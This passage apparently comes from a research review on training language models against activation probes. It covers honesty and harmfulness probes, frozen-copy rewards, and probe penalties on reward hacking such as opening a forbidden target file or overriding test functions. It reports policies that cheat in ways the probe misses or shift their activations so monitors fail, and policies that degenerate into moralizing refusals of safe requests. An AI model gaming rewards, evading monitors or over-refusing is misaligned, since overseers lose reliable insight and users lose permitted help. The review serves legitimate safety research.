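Progress during training was uneven too. By step 60 the policy properly retracted half of the false claims that the probes caught, which was the easier way to earn reward, but corrected fewer than 3%. By step 96 retractions had dropped to 21% and corrections had risen to 10%, presumably because λ had made retractions less rewarding. At the end of training, the policy handled about 52% of caught claims properly in a single attempt, no more than at step 60. The later steps mainly turned retractions into corrections and reduced the false claims in ordinary answers, which had not fallen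 by step 60.

About 3% of the answers with insertions went badly wrong. In one, the policy correctly fixed a mistake about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, but later said it knew of no such case. From then on, it alternated between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it. Prasad and colleagues had never trained the policy on answers with insertions, and they think doing so would solve the problem. Even if the derailed answers had contained no false claims at all, they would explain only about three of the 58 points in the headline figure.

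### Whether the probes still worked afterwards

Training against a probe could also ruin it as a monitor, but the evidence here is fairly reassuring. In the main test, the probes that find false claims had been fitted to the original model's activations but ran on the trained policy's. Without insertions, they caught 61% of the false claims, compared with 62% for the untrained model. With insertions, the figure fell from 62% to 56%. The probes may have become slightly worse at reading the policy, or the insertions may have prevented the easier errors and left the more convincing ones.

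These probes never supplied the reward, so the two reward probes matter more. Prasad and colleagues had the trained policy write 32 interventions for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to pick one, reading first the policy's own activations and then the frozen copy's. The chosen intervention succeeded about 55% of the time either way. Developers can therefore run the trained policy and its probes without keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

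This test isn't very sensitive to a loss of probe accuracy. A single attempt by the trained policy succeeded 52% of the time, and choosing among 32 attempts added only about three percentage points. For untrained Gemma, the same selection raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. When most attempts are about equally good, a probe can become noticeably worse at ranking them without changing the final result much. The AUROC of the reward probes on the trained policy's activations would be a better measure, especially if compared with the AUROC of newly fitted probes.

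### Was behaviour easier to change than representations?

In the announcement, Prasad and colleagues conclude from the transfer result that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations", but the experiment can't show which is easier. The reward came from the frozen copy's activations, so a change in the policy's own activations could raise the reward only if it also changed the text. The fact that the old probes still work shows only that ordinary training drift did them little harm over 360 steps.

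The paper itself claims only that, in this setting, learning the desired behaviour was easier than evading the probe by writing text that scores well without repairing anything. This narrower claim fits the evidence better. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of research on training against model internals, suggests that the model learned honest behaviour because it was easy to find, since a model can readily learn to state the facts it knows and admit ignorance about the rest. If so, the result may not carry over to tasks where good behaviour is much harder to discover than a persuasive imitation.

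The short training run also limits the claim. It covered many interventions but only 360 updates, and the rate of successful corrections was still rising when it stopped. Gao and colleagues' policies also improved at first, before continued training against the reward models made them worse. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimization might change the outcome.

A more serious weakness is that Gemini provided both the labels for the probes and the final grades, with much the same prompts and tools. If Gemini makes a systematic mistake, the probes will learn it, the policy may learn to exploit it, and the final evaluation will record an improvement. One of the paper's randomly chosen examples suggests how this could happen. The policy had written that the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. It then said it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition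 in that year and told the reader to check the source. Gemini counted this as a successful retraction. But the Commission did block the merger, in 2019, and a reader would probably conclude that it never had.

A stock expression of doubt can thus earn full marks. Successful retractions are also more common than successful corrections, covering 36% of the caught false claims in the main test compared with 22%. Goodfire's researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, using their own web searches, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with Gemini. The in-context reduction is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends only on Gemini's verdicts on claims, which are more clear-cut than its grades for interventions.

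Prasad and colleagues report no run without the text checks, which withheld reward from garbled and vague interventions, and no run in which the reward probes read the policy's own activations during training. It is therefore hard to tell whether the good outcome was due to the frozen copy, the text checks, the small number of updates or the ease of the task.

Two results would count against their explanation. To test the narrower claim, they could continue training for several thousand steps, with and without the text checks, and have people or an unrelated model with web search grade the interventions. If the probes' score kept rising while those grades fell, fooling the probes would have become easier than improving the interventions. Testing the broader claim requires a run in which the reward comes from the policy's own activations, so that changing representations can also raise the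 reward. They could then run the original Gemma and the trained policy on the same interventions. If the probes gave the policy's activations much higher scores for identical text, and false claims remained as common as before, then changing representations would have been easier than reducing false claims.

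## Harmfulness probes, with and without gradients through the score

Prasad and colleagues took every reward from a frozen copy, so their run could not test what happens when training can change the scored activations directly. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this on a different task, training a language model to stop helping with harmful requests. Libon and colleagues, who published in September, trained with gradients flowing through the probe scores. In November, Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and data, and added a detached reward computed on a frozen copy.

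Both groups started from policies that comply with harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 has no built-in moderation. Llama 3 8B Instruct normally refuses, so the researchers first removed the direction in its activations that refusals depend on. Any later drop in harmfulness must therefore come from the new training.

### A fixed probe and a refitted one

At each of 50 steps, Libon and colleagues have the policy answer eight harmful and eight benign prompts. The probe, or set of probes, reads every token of the answers at layer 19. The loss is

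loss = (1/N)·Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β·KL(p₀ ‖ p),

where N is the number of tokens, zₖ(hₜ) is probe k's reading of token t, and p₀ and p are the output distributions of the original and the current policy. If a single probe read three tokens as 1.5, −0.4 and −1.2, they would contribute 2.5, 0.6 and 0, and the first part of the loss would be their average, 1.03. The weight β is 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama. Because the KL penalty covers only ordinary exchanges, it does not limit how the answers to harmful requests can change.

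With a fixed probe, the probe loss fell to zero, meaning the probe classified every token as benign by a clear margin. The policy still helped with harmful requests. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how much it helps with the harmful purpose. On 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set, the average score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. The activations of harmful and benign answers had shifted together to the benign side of the probe's boundary.

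In other runs, Libon and colleagues refitted the probe after every policy update. Each refit took up to 2,000 steps and used the current policy's activations on the original 750 harmful and 750 benign completions. Harmfulness fell sharply in these runs. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 prompts from ClearHarm, a second test set that was not used to choose the checkpoints. In the prefilled version, an attacker writes the opening of the answer, such as a promise of a step-by-step guide, and the policy must continue it.

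| | Mistral, direct | Mistral, prefilled | Llama, direct | Llama, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| One fixed probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 16 fixed probes | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| One refitted probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 16 refitted probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of good and bad answers and never reads activations. It did reasonably well on direct requests to Mistral but offered little protection when the attacker had written the start of the answer. Even the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.59 on these prefilled answers, against 0.09 on direct requests. Refitted probes did much better on prefilled answers. But Libon and colleagues say the results can't establish that the policies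 are secure, because the attackers did not adapt to the probe training.

The sets of 16 probes, which have curved boundaries, worked better than the single linear probe, although both detected harmful text about equally well before training. Detection accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how a judge would behave as a training target, as it was for Su and colleagues' video judges. On Mistral, varying the number of probes in a set between one and 64 had little effect, so part of the advantage could be chance.

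### Low scores without refusals

The probe loss penalizes certain activations and gives no example of a good answer. The policies trained against refitted probes learned several ways to avoid harm, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests.

When the Llama policy had to write a tutorial on making a bomb, it explained that "bomb" can describe an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, it promised one and then counted from 1 to 61. Some answers had the form of the harmful document but contained only placeholders. Repetitive or broken text was also common, particularly from Mistral.

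StrongREJECT gives low scores to both broken text and polite refusals, so the scores in the table don't distinguish a safe policy from one that produces broken text in response to harmful requests. The tests of general ability would not reveal the problem either, because they cover knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The damage seems mostly confined to harmful requests. The policies fully or partly refused no more than 6% of 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

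To test how durable the change was, Libon and colleagues also searched the trained policies for a refusal direction and removed it, the procedure that had originally made Llama harmful. Scores on direct requests changed by between −0.03 and +0.07 for policies trained with refitted probes, while the standard Llama went from 0.09 to 0.76. The small changes are partly expected, since policies that rarely refuse have few refusals to remove.

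Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, a more ordinary intervention, undid the training completely. The Llama policy trained with 16 refitted probes went from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama ended at only 0.12. Libon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the fine-tuning overrides the small set of added weights that stored the earlier training. Whatever the reason, this result weakens the conjecture that superficial compliance is harder when the objective applies to internals, because the safety from ordinary output-based training lasted longer in this comparison.

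### Honesty under pressure

The same method worked more cleanly for honesty. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons in text before answering, against probes for dishonesty at 16 of its layers. They tested it on MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. Before training, the model stayed consistent with its beliefs on 47% of 100 prompts. This rose to 63% with a single refitted probe, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes, and 75% with a set of linear probes. General ability held steady.

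The policy's answers stayed coherent after honesty training. When a prompt demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the untrained policy wrote about fictitious whistleblowers and a fictitious secret congressional hearing. After training, it responded that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. The policy had an obvious alternative to the false answer, because it had already learned the true one. That may explain why honesty training avoided the broken text seen with harmful requests, and it fits the explanation that *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* gave for the hallucination result.

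The size of the gain is uncertain. With 100 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of four to five points. Libon and colleagues also used those same prompts to choose the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints, which biases the result upward. They report honesty results only for refitted probes, so it is unknown whether a fixed probe would have failed here too.

### A reward from a frozen copy

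Fel and colleagues kept the starting models, the data and the KL penalty, but changed how the score reaches the policy. Their reader is a difference of means, the average activation on harmful answers minus the average on safe ones. In the main version, a frozen copy of the original model rereads each answer and the reader scores the copy's activations. Each token then receives a cost made up of its own reading and the discounted readings of the tokens after it:

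Gₜ = zₜ + γ·zₜ₊₁ + γ²·zₜ₊₂ + …

If four tokens have readings of 0, 0, 4 and 0, and γ is 0.5, their penalties are 1, 2, 4 and 0. Training makes each token less likely in proportion to its penalty, so the policy learns to avoid the words that lead into harmful content as well as the content itself. No gradient passes through the readings. Discounts that spread the penalty over one to ten tokens worked best. With a horizon of 100 tokens, harmfulness was several times higher, apparently because the penalty was spread over the whole opening of the answer.

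For comparison, Fel and colleagues retrained the same models with an attached linear probe, refitted after every update. From each run, they selected the least harmful checkpoint that kept 95% of the original general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. Without the second condition, a policy that never answered would have been selected.

| | Harmfulness | Harmfulness, prefilled | Safe prompts answered | Unseen safe prompts answered | AUROC of the original probe |
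|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, attached probe | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 0.71 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, attached probe | 0.19 | 0.21 | 90% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 86% | 81% | 0.85 |

The harmfulness columns show StrongREJECT scores on JailbreakBench. The reward from the frozen copy almost eliminated harmful help, including after a prefilled opening, but it also made the policies refuse more safe requests. On the prompts used to select the checkpoint, they refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% with the attached probe. On unseen prompts, the Mistral policy left a third of the safe requests unanswered. For Mistral, neither method is better on both harm and refusals. For Llama,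 the frozen copy adds only a few refusals and is clearly the better choice on these figures.

The attached probe may work better than this comparison suggests. On ClearHarm, the rerun with a single attached probe gave harmfulness scores of 0.21 for Mistral and 0.30 for Llama, whereas Libon and colleagues had reported 0.06 and 0.22 with one probe, and 0.01 and 0.05 with 16. The frozen copy scored 0.01 and 0.03 on the same test set, hardly better than the 16 probes. These figures are hard to compare directly because the selection rules differed. When Fel and colleagues used the attached loss at its original strength, harmfulness also fell to between 0.05 and 0.07, but the policies then answered only 36% to 52% of the safe prompts, far fewer than the refusal rates in the earlier paper would suggest. One possible reason is that Fel and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, whereas half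 of the earlier training prompts were benign.

The comparison also changes both the reader and how its score reaches the policy. Fel and colleagues tried other readers on the same frozen copy, and these did much worse against a prefilled opening, with harmfulness scores of 0.31 to 0.44 instead of 0.02 to 0.04. The attached probe scored 0.21, so moving the scoring to a frozen copy doesn't by itself explain the low harmfulness. The choice of reader had a large effect, perhaps because a difference of means follows how activations change with harmful content, while a classifier learns whatever combination best separates its training examples.

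They also used the difference of means on the policy's own activations, refitting it after each update but keeping the score detached. On Mistral, harmfulness was 0.01, the same as with the frozen copy, and the policy answered 80% of the safe prompts. Over 50 updates, using the frozen copy made little difference when no gradient passed through the score.

### Two meanings of "frozen"

The two studies seem to disagree about freezing because they freeze different parts of the system. Libon and colleagues fix only the probe's weights while the policy's activations keep changing, and they conclude that frozen probes are easy to exploit. In the later study, Fel and colleagues get their best results from a frozen reader, in which the whole model that supplies the activations is frozen.

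Refitting a probe and freezing a whole model both address the mismatch between the probe and the activations it reads. Refitting adapts the probe to the new activations, while a frozen copy of the model preserves the activations that suited the old probe. In the later study, Fel and colleagues ran a fixed attached probe on the policy's own activations. Harmfulness stalled between 0.53 and 0.62, as expected from the earlier paper's results, and refitting the probe brought it down. The two papers agree on this point, based on separate sets of runs.

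### What happened to the original probe

Attached training weakened the probe that developers would have had before training. Fel and colleagues had each trained policy read 1,000 labelled answers from a public dataset and applied the original probe to the resulting activations. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used in training was fixed or refitted. A new linear probe fitted to the trained policy reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, so the policy still represented harmfulness in a form that a simple probe could find.

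When the same probe supplied a detached reward, the original-probe AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. To better isolate the direct gradient, Fel and colleagues ran a control experiment. They started with a loss that took its harm readings from the frozen copy, so its gradient could reach the policy only through the probabilities of the tokens the policy wrote. Then they added only the attached loss of a fixed probe on the policy's own activations. On Mistral, this lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67. On Llama, the AUROC started at 0.84 and ended at 0.74. This is good evidence that the direct gradient causes the drop, although adding a loss also increases the total pressure on the policy, and each comparison uses one run.

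Libon and colleagues did not report how well the original probe worked after training with refitted probes. Their claim that monitoring survives is about new probes, which reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. Both studies found that a refitted probe works. The later one also found that a developer who kept using the old probe would get unreliable readings, even though the training loss would look fine. Refitting takes little work if the developer has labelled examples, as was the case here, because the developer can run the same 1,500 completions through any new version of the policy and reuse their labels.

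An earlier experiment on toxic language supports the same conclusion. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, compared two uses of a probe, as a loss during supervised fine-tuning and as a source of labels for preference pairs. They found that whether the original probe stays usable depends on the training method. It stayed usable after preference-based training, in which the probe ranks answers and no gradient needs to pass through it. Probes refitted after training worked well with both methods.

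### What longer training did

Fifty updates are few, so Fel and colleagues continued some runs for longer. With the frozen copy, the usual measurements remained excellent. The original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 after 400 updates on Mistral and 0.86 after 1,000 on Llama, and harmfulness remained at 0.01.

The answers had become useless. Replies to harmful requests had grown to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralizing speeches or strings of refusal phrases. Asked for a defamatory article about a president, the Mistral policy wrote "I am not a lawyer and I strongly condemn any illegal activities" and continued with similar statements. The Llama policy strung together fragments about what was not ethical, legal or acceptable. The two policies answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts.

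The frozen copy kept correctly classifying this text as harmless. The policy had learned to produce text that the judge scored well but no user would want, without changing the scored activations of any fixed text. This is the kind of over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured with judges of finished outputs. The KL penalty probably did little to prevent the over-optimization because it applied only to ordinary exchanges. Fel and colleagues conclude that a penalty on length or on distance from the original policy would still be needed.

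The attached probe did worse over the same period, because both the text and the monitor failed. After 1,000 updates, Mistral's reply to the request for a defamatory article was a string of stray letters and commas. The original probe's AUROC on that model had fallen to 0.30 by update 400, so it ranked a harmful answer below a safe one about 70% of the time. Refitted probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

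These results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and training changed only small sets of added weights. Fel and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed, and Libon and colleagues report repeated seeds only for the later fine-tuning on new conversations. The large differences, such as 0.05 against 0.6 for refitted and fixed probes, appear on both models and in both papers, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences, such as AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.87, could easily be noise.

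### The dispute over training on internals

These studies came more than a year into a debate about whether to train models against the tools used to inspect them. In March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in his essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model arrived at it or on the tools they use to inspect that process. He reasoned that developers need those tools to detect misbehavior, and that training against them would teach the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, had made a similar point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

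The argument resumed in February 2026, when Goodfire, the company that employs Fel and colleagues, presented *intentional design*, a research programme for guiding what models learn through their internals. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, responded to the programme's critics in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He defended this kind of research without endorsing its use in the most advanced models. Nanda points out that all training puts pressure on some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to accept this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Some requirements, such as that a model do the right thing for the right reason, may also be easier to state in terms of internals.

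Nanda also takes the opposing case seriously. He considers the strongest worry to be that interpretability should be a test set, a source of evidence not used in training. He also argues that gradient descent usually takes the easiest path, so a training signal only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. His post lists several open questions, and the two harmfulness studies answer some of them for their own setting.

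After training against a single fixed probe, Libon and colleagues could still refit a probe on these models, with AUROCs of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, no lower than before. Over 50 updates, the original probe lost at most about 0.03 of its AUROC when the score was detached, so that no gradients passed through it, and more than 0.2 when it was attached. The experiments so far show no sign that reinforcement learning is more dangerous than backpropagation through the probe. A commenter on the post had expected it to be, because it might teach a policy to avoid many probes at once, while backpropagation would break only the probe it passed through.

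Nanda was more concerned about probes that developers refit during training. He expected these to work better but to produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all. Refitted probes did work better. The language-model runs have not produced models that are hard to probe, apart from lower readings in some later layers when Libon and colleagues refitted the probe from scratch after every update. Longer training could still do so, since Fel and colleagues produced this effect in a small toy network.

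Mowshowitz's rule holds up in part. Attached training quickly defeated the probe it was applied to, while the loss looked good. It did not remove the information, so the stronger prediction, that developers would become unable to tell what the model is doing, failed in this setting. But harmful text is easy for a person to recognize, which makes it a poor test of that prediction. Wehner and Fritz say the same of toxicity, and expect probe training to be most useful for behaviour such as deception, which outputs may not reveal. The labelled examples needed to refit a probe would also be much harder to get for such behaviour.

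The honesty experiment comes closer, but its monitoring result of 0.98 to 0.99 is for instructed lies of the kind used to fit the probes. On the MASK prompts, where Libon and colleagues measured the improvement in honesty, a newly fitted probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training barely changed the AUROC, but the probe was already too weak to be much of a safeguard.

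Neither harmfulness study includes the independent test that critics want, which would use a detector that training has not influenced. This could be a probe for a different kind of misbehaviour or a tool that describes activations in words. A refitted probe is not independent in this way, because it looks for the same concept as the probe that guided training and uses the same kind of labels. Nanda replies that interpretability consists of many techniques and that breaking one may leave others intact, but neither study tests this.

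Steven Byrnes takes a position between the two camps in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with Mowshowitz about the straightforward training of language models, but considers the risk smaller when the reward cannot directly change the states that the detector reads. His example is the human brain, which he argues stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. The frozen copy achieves a similar separation more crudely, by duplicating the whole model. Byrnes adds in a later footnote that even then, if a plan that escapes the detector happens to occur, reward will make it more frequent. The moralizing answers in the long runs with the frozen copy seem to have spread this way.

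## Probes as a penalty on cheating

In the harmfulness experiments, the probe supplied the whole reward, so no part of the reward favoured harmful answers. But the task reward itself often favours the unwanted behaviour. For example, a coding policy gets full reward when its program passes the tests, even if it tampered with them. Developers can then subtract a penalty based on a probe that detects cheating. With this penalty, the policy gets the most reward by cheating in ways the probe misses, unless honest work is rewarded equally.

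### A forbidden file

Fel and colleagues built a simple version of this conflict with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The policy plays Countdown, a game in which it combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It reads the numbers from one file and submits expressions until one is right. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. A second file, target.txt, contains the target itself, and the prompt forbids opening it. A policy that succeeds on attempt n earns

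reward = 0.8 + 0.2/n,

so a first attempt earns 1 and a second earns 0.9. Failure earns 0. There are two ways to earn the full reward reliably. The policy can open the forbidden file, or it can learn that the target is always the lowest number in the interval.

Fel and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of attempts at the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero.

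The penalty starts from M, the probe's highest reading on any token of an attempt, and compares it with the other attempts in the same group of 32:

s = (M − group mean of M) / (group standard deviation of M),

penalized reward = reward − λ·s.

The weight λ is at most 0.4. Suppose it is 0.4, and one attempt opens the file, succeeds at once, and has a reading two standard deviations above the mean. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.2. The reward for an honest attempt that succeeds on the second try, with a reading half a standard deviation below the mean, rises from 0.9 to 1.1.

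The training program reduces the penalty's weight, λ, in groups whose rewards vary less than they did at the start. If every attempt in a group opens the file and succeeds immediately, the rewards are all equal, so λ is zero and there is no penalty. The penalty therefore has to work while some attempts are still honest, a period that lasts only a few updates in ordinary training.

The readings came from either a linear probe or a difference of means. The probe was fitted to the starting model's activations at the moment it calls a tool, to separate forbidden calls from permitted ones. The difference of means was between honest and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. Fel and colleagues compared a detached score on the policy's own activations, an attached score on the same activations, and a score from a frozen copy of another model, Qwen3.6-35B. They trained for 150 updates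 and averaged the results over three seeds.

| | Peeking, Countdown | Honest solving, Countdown | Peeking, chess | Honest solving, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.15 | – | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Penalty from the policy's own activations | near 0 | 0.96–0.98 | at most 0.004 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Penalty from the frozen copy | near 0 | 0.96–0.98 | at most 0.004 | 0.71 |

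All three penalties suppressed peeking within about ten updates. A penalty along a random direction in the activations did not suppress it, so the effect depended on what the probe measured.

The chess columns come from 512 puzzles that the policies never trained on. The solution to each puzzle was in another forbidden file, best_move.txt. Policies that had learned to peek in Countdown also peeked here, and policies trained with a penalty almost never did. The two tasks have the same format, so this is fairly limited generalization. The frozen copy gave the best chess result, but it was also a much larger model, and its size may have mattered more than the freezing.

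Countdown is a favourable case for the penalty because the honest method is easy to learn and gets as much reward as the forbidden one. Once the policy has found the honest method, the task reward and the penalty stop conflicting. A program could also detect peeking by searching for the file name, so the experiment tests what a probe penalty does in training but doesn't show that this task needed a probe.

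### The probe after training

All three penalties produced good behaviour, but they affected the original probe differently. Fel and colleagues ran the starting model's recorded attempts through each trained policy and applied the probe from before training. They measured the probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on forbidden and permitted calls and would be 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with an attached score and was between 0.87 and 0.90 with the other two score sources. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case.

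A developer who checked only behaviour would have rated the attached run a complete success, although its monitor was by then little better than chance. A refitted probe's direction had also turned furthest from the original in that run, with a cosine similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the other policies.

Even the better results are a clear loss, since a fall from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 means at least five times as many errors. The penalty probably didn't cause most of this decline, because the original probe declined about as much when the frozen copy supplied the score and the policy's own activations never entered the reward. Training on the task is the more likely cause.

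Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) make that claim explicitly in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. In their coding environment, a policy can earn reward by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. Training adds a penalty from a deception detector that reads the policy's activations. Policies remained honest when both the detector penalty and the KL penalty were strong enough. In other settings, training produced policies that cheated undetected.

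The two penalties probably work better together because the detector was built for a model close to the starting policy. But a strong KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn about the task.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations drift away from the detector during reinforcement learning with or without a penalty. They argue that a detached penalty gives the policy an incentive to change only its text, as the sampling term described earlier would imply. If they are right, developers should expect some probe decay in any long training run and shouldn't read it as evidence that the policy is evading the probe.

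### Probe decay without a penalty

Ordinary fine-tuning shows how large this background decay can be. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fitted linear probes to two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models without using the probes' scores and left the probes unchanged. The probes detected harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse.

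Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more for only 1% to 3% of probes. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights did so for 43%, and fine-tuning combined with quantization did so for 54%. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

How much a probe degraded also depended on the concept it detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for refusal. Fine-tuning a model to refuse more left the refusal probes mostly intact, so training a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe that detects it.

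AUROC can understate the practical damage because monitors usually operate at a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. For the high-stakes probes, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Two other papers report similar decay. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) repeats Duan's comparison on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds that probes deteriorate after refusal training but not after quantization alone. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes did little better than guessing within 1,500 further training steps in all six pairs of probe and model.

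The information a probe reads usually survives when the model changes. Duan restored all 111 probes that needed repair without new labels. The repair runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old probe works again. However, these models had not been trained against their probes, and the repair may work less well on models that have been.

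Probes also don't always decay. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. Bluffing, which meant answering "derivable" without a valid proof, earned a fixed reward even when the answer was false. Answering "underivable" earned more, but only if the model supplied a certificate that a checker accepted. The starting model's certificates passed 77% of the time, so if a valid certificate earned 1.2 times the reward for bluffing, an honest attempt earned only 0.92 times that reward on average. At ratios like this, most runs drifted towards bluffing. On the easier version of the task, a linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still read the true answer after the model had stopped giving it.

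These results make a fall in a probe's accuracy hard to interpret on its own. To attribute the fall to a penalty, a developer needs a second run with the same task, data and number of updates but no penalty.

### Penalizing or discarding

The most detailed study of detached penalties is Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and repeated every run with ten seeds. Their main environment consists of programming problems. A program that compiles earns 0.5, and one that passes the tests earns another 3. The policy can cheat by defining its own test-running function, which replaces the real one.

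Earlier environments, including the one in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, relied on prompts, prior fine-tuning or a length penalty to produce cheating. Here, cheating emerged without any of these in all unmonitored runs on the standard problems.

The probe was a small attention network trained to detect deception in unrelated data. It read the policy's activations, and each answer it flagged lost 3 points. Most runs still ended in cheating. The policies also solved slightly fewer problems honestly than before training.

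The probe was too weak for this penalty to make cheating less rewarding than honest attempts, even before the policy adapted to it. On held-out programming answers, the probe caught 51% of cheats and wrongly flagged about 10% of honest answers. A cheat therefore earned 3.5 when the probe missed it and 0.5 when the probe caught it, an average of 1.97. An honest attempt had a success rate of around 35% when cheating usually began to rise sharply, so it earned an average of about 1.26 after false alarms.

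Average reward doesn't fully explain how well a monitor suppresses cheating. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose verdicts were correct except for random errors. With a 90% accurate monitor, cheating gets an average reward of 0.8 and honest attempts about 1.25, and cheating was less common. By the same calculation, cheating should still be the more rewarding choice with a 70% accurate monitor, yet that monitor suppressed it at least as well as the real ones. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but a real probe repeatedly misses the same kinds of answer, and training can make those answers more common.

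The policies first shifted toward cheats that the probe would have missed in the original model too. Once cheating was widespread, their activations also changed. Wong and colleagues measured this change by running the same text through the trained policy and the original model. The probe's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, averaged 0.24 lower on the trained policy's activations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

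They conclude, contrary to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, that an ordinary penalty is enough to make a policy's representations evade a probe. Drift alone could also lower the scores, so the conclusion depends on comparisons between runs. Larger and more frequent penalties were correlated with larger shifts, but only weakly (−0.24, or about 6% of the variation). Runs that discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them are a better comparison, because their activations did not shift at all.

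An example shows why discarding might make this difference. Suppose a group contains four answers to one problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and the result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. Here are the values before the usual division by the group's spread:

| Answer | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty | Advantage after discarding |
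|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cheat | 0.5 | −0.75 | Not used |
| Missed cheat | 3.5 | +2.25 | +2.0 |
| Failed honest attempt | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.0 |
| Failed honest attempt | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.0 |

With the penalty, training makes the flagged cheat less likely and the missed cheat more likely. The only relevant difference between them is whether the probe flagged them, so the policy learns something about the probe from each such group. Discarding the flagged answer removes this contrast but not the missed cheat's advantage, and some runs that used discarding still ended in cheating that the probe had missed.

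Fel and colleagues found that discarding attempts was unreliable in Countdown as well. When they removed every attempt that opened the forbidden file, the model stayed honest in only one of three seeds. Removing an attempt cancels its reward but does not make peeking less likely, so other changes during training may still make peeking more frequent.

Stronger penalties reduced cheating in the programming environment, but when the penalty grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs degenerated into answers that were almost all wrong. With weak penalties, the policy cheated and occasionally received a penalty.

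Better training data for the probe helped considerably. Wong and colleagues fitted a second probe to answers from three runs that had ended in cheating, and its AUROC on held-out answers was 0.98. Used as a penalty, it suppressed cheating in repeats of those three runs and on seven new seeds. The activations did not shift in the repeated runs, but on the new seeds the probe's scores fell by 0.32, a larger drop than with the weaker probe. As in the attached Countdown run, the policy behaved well while the monitor got worse.

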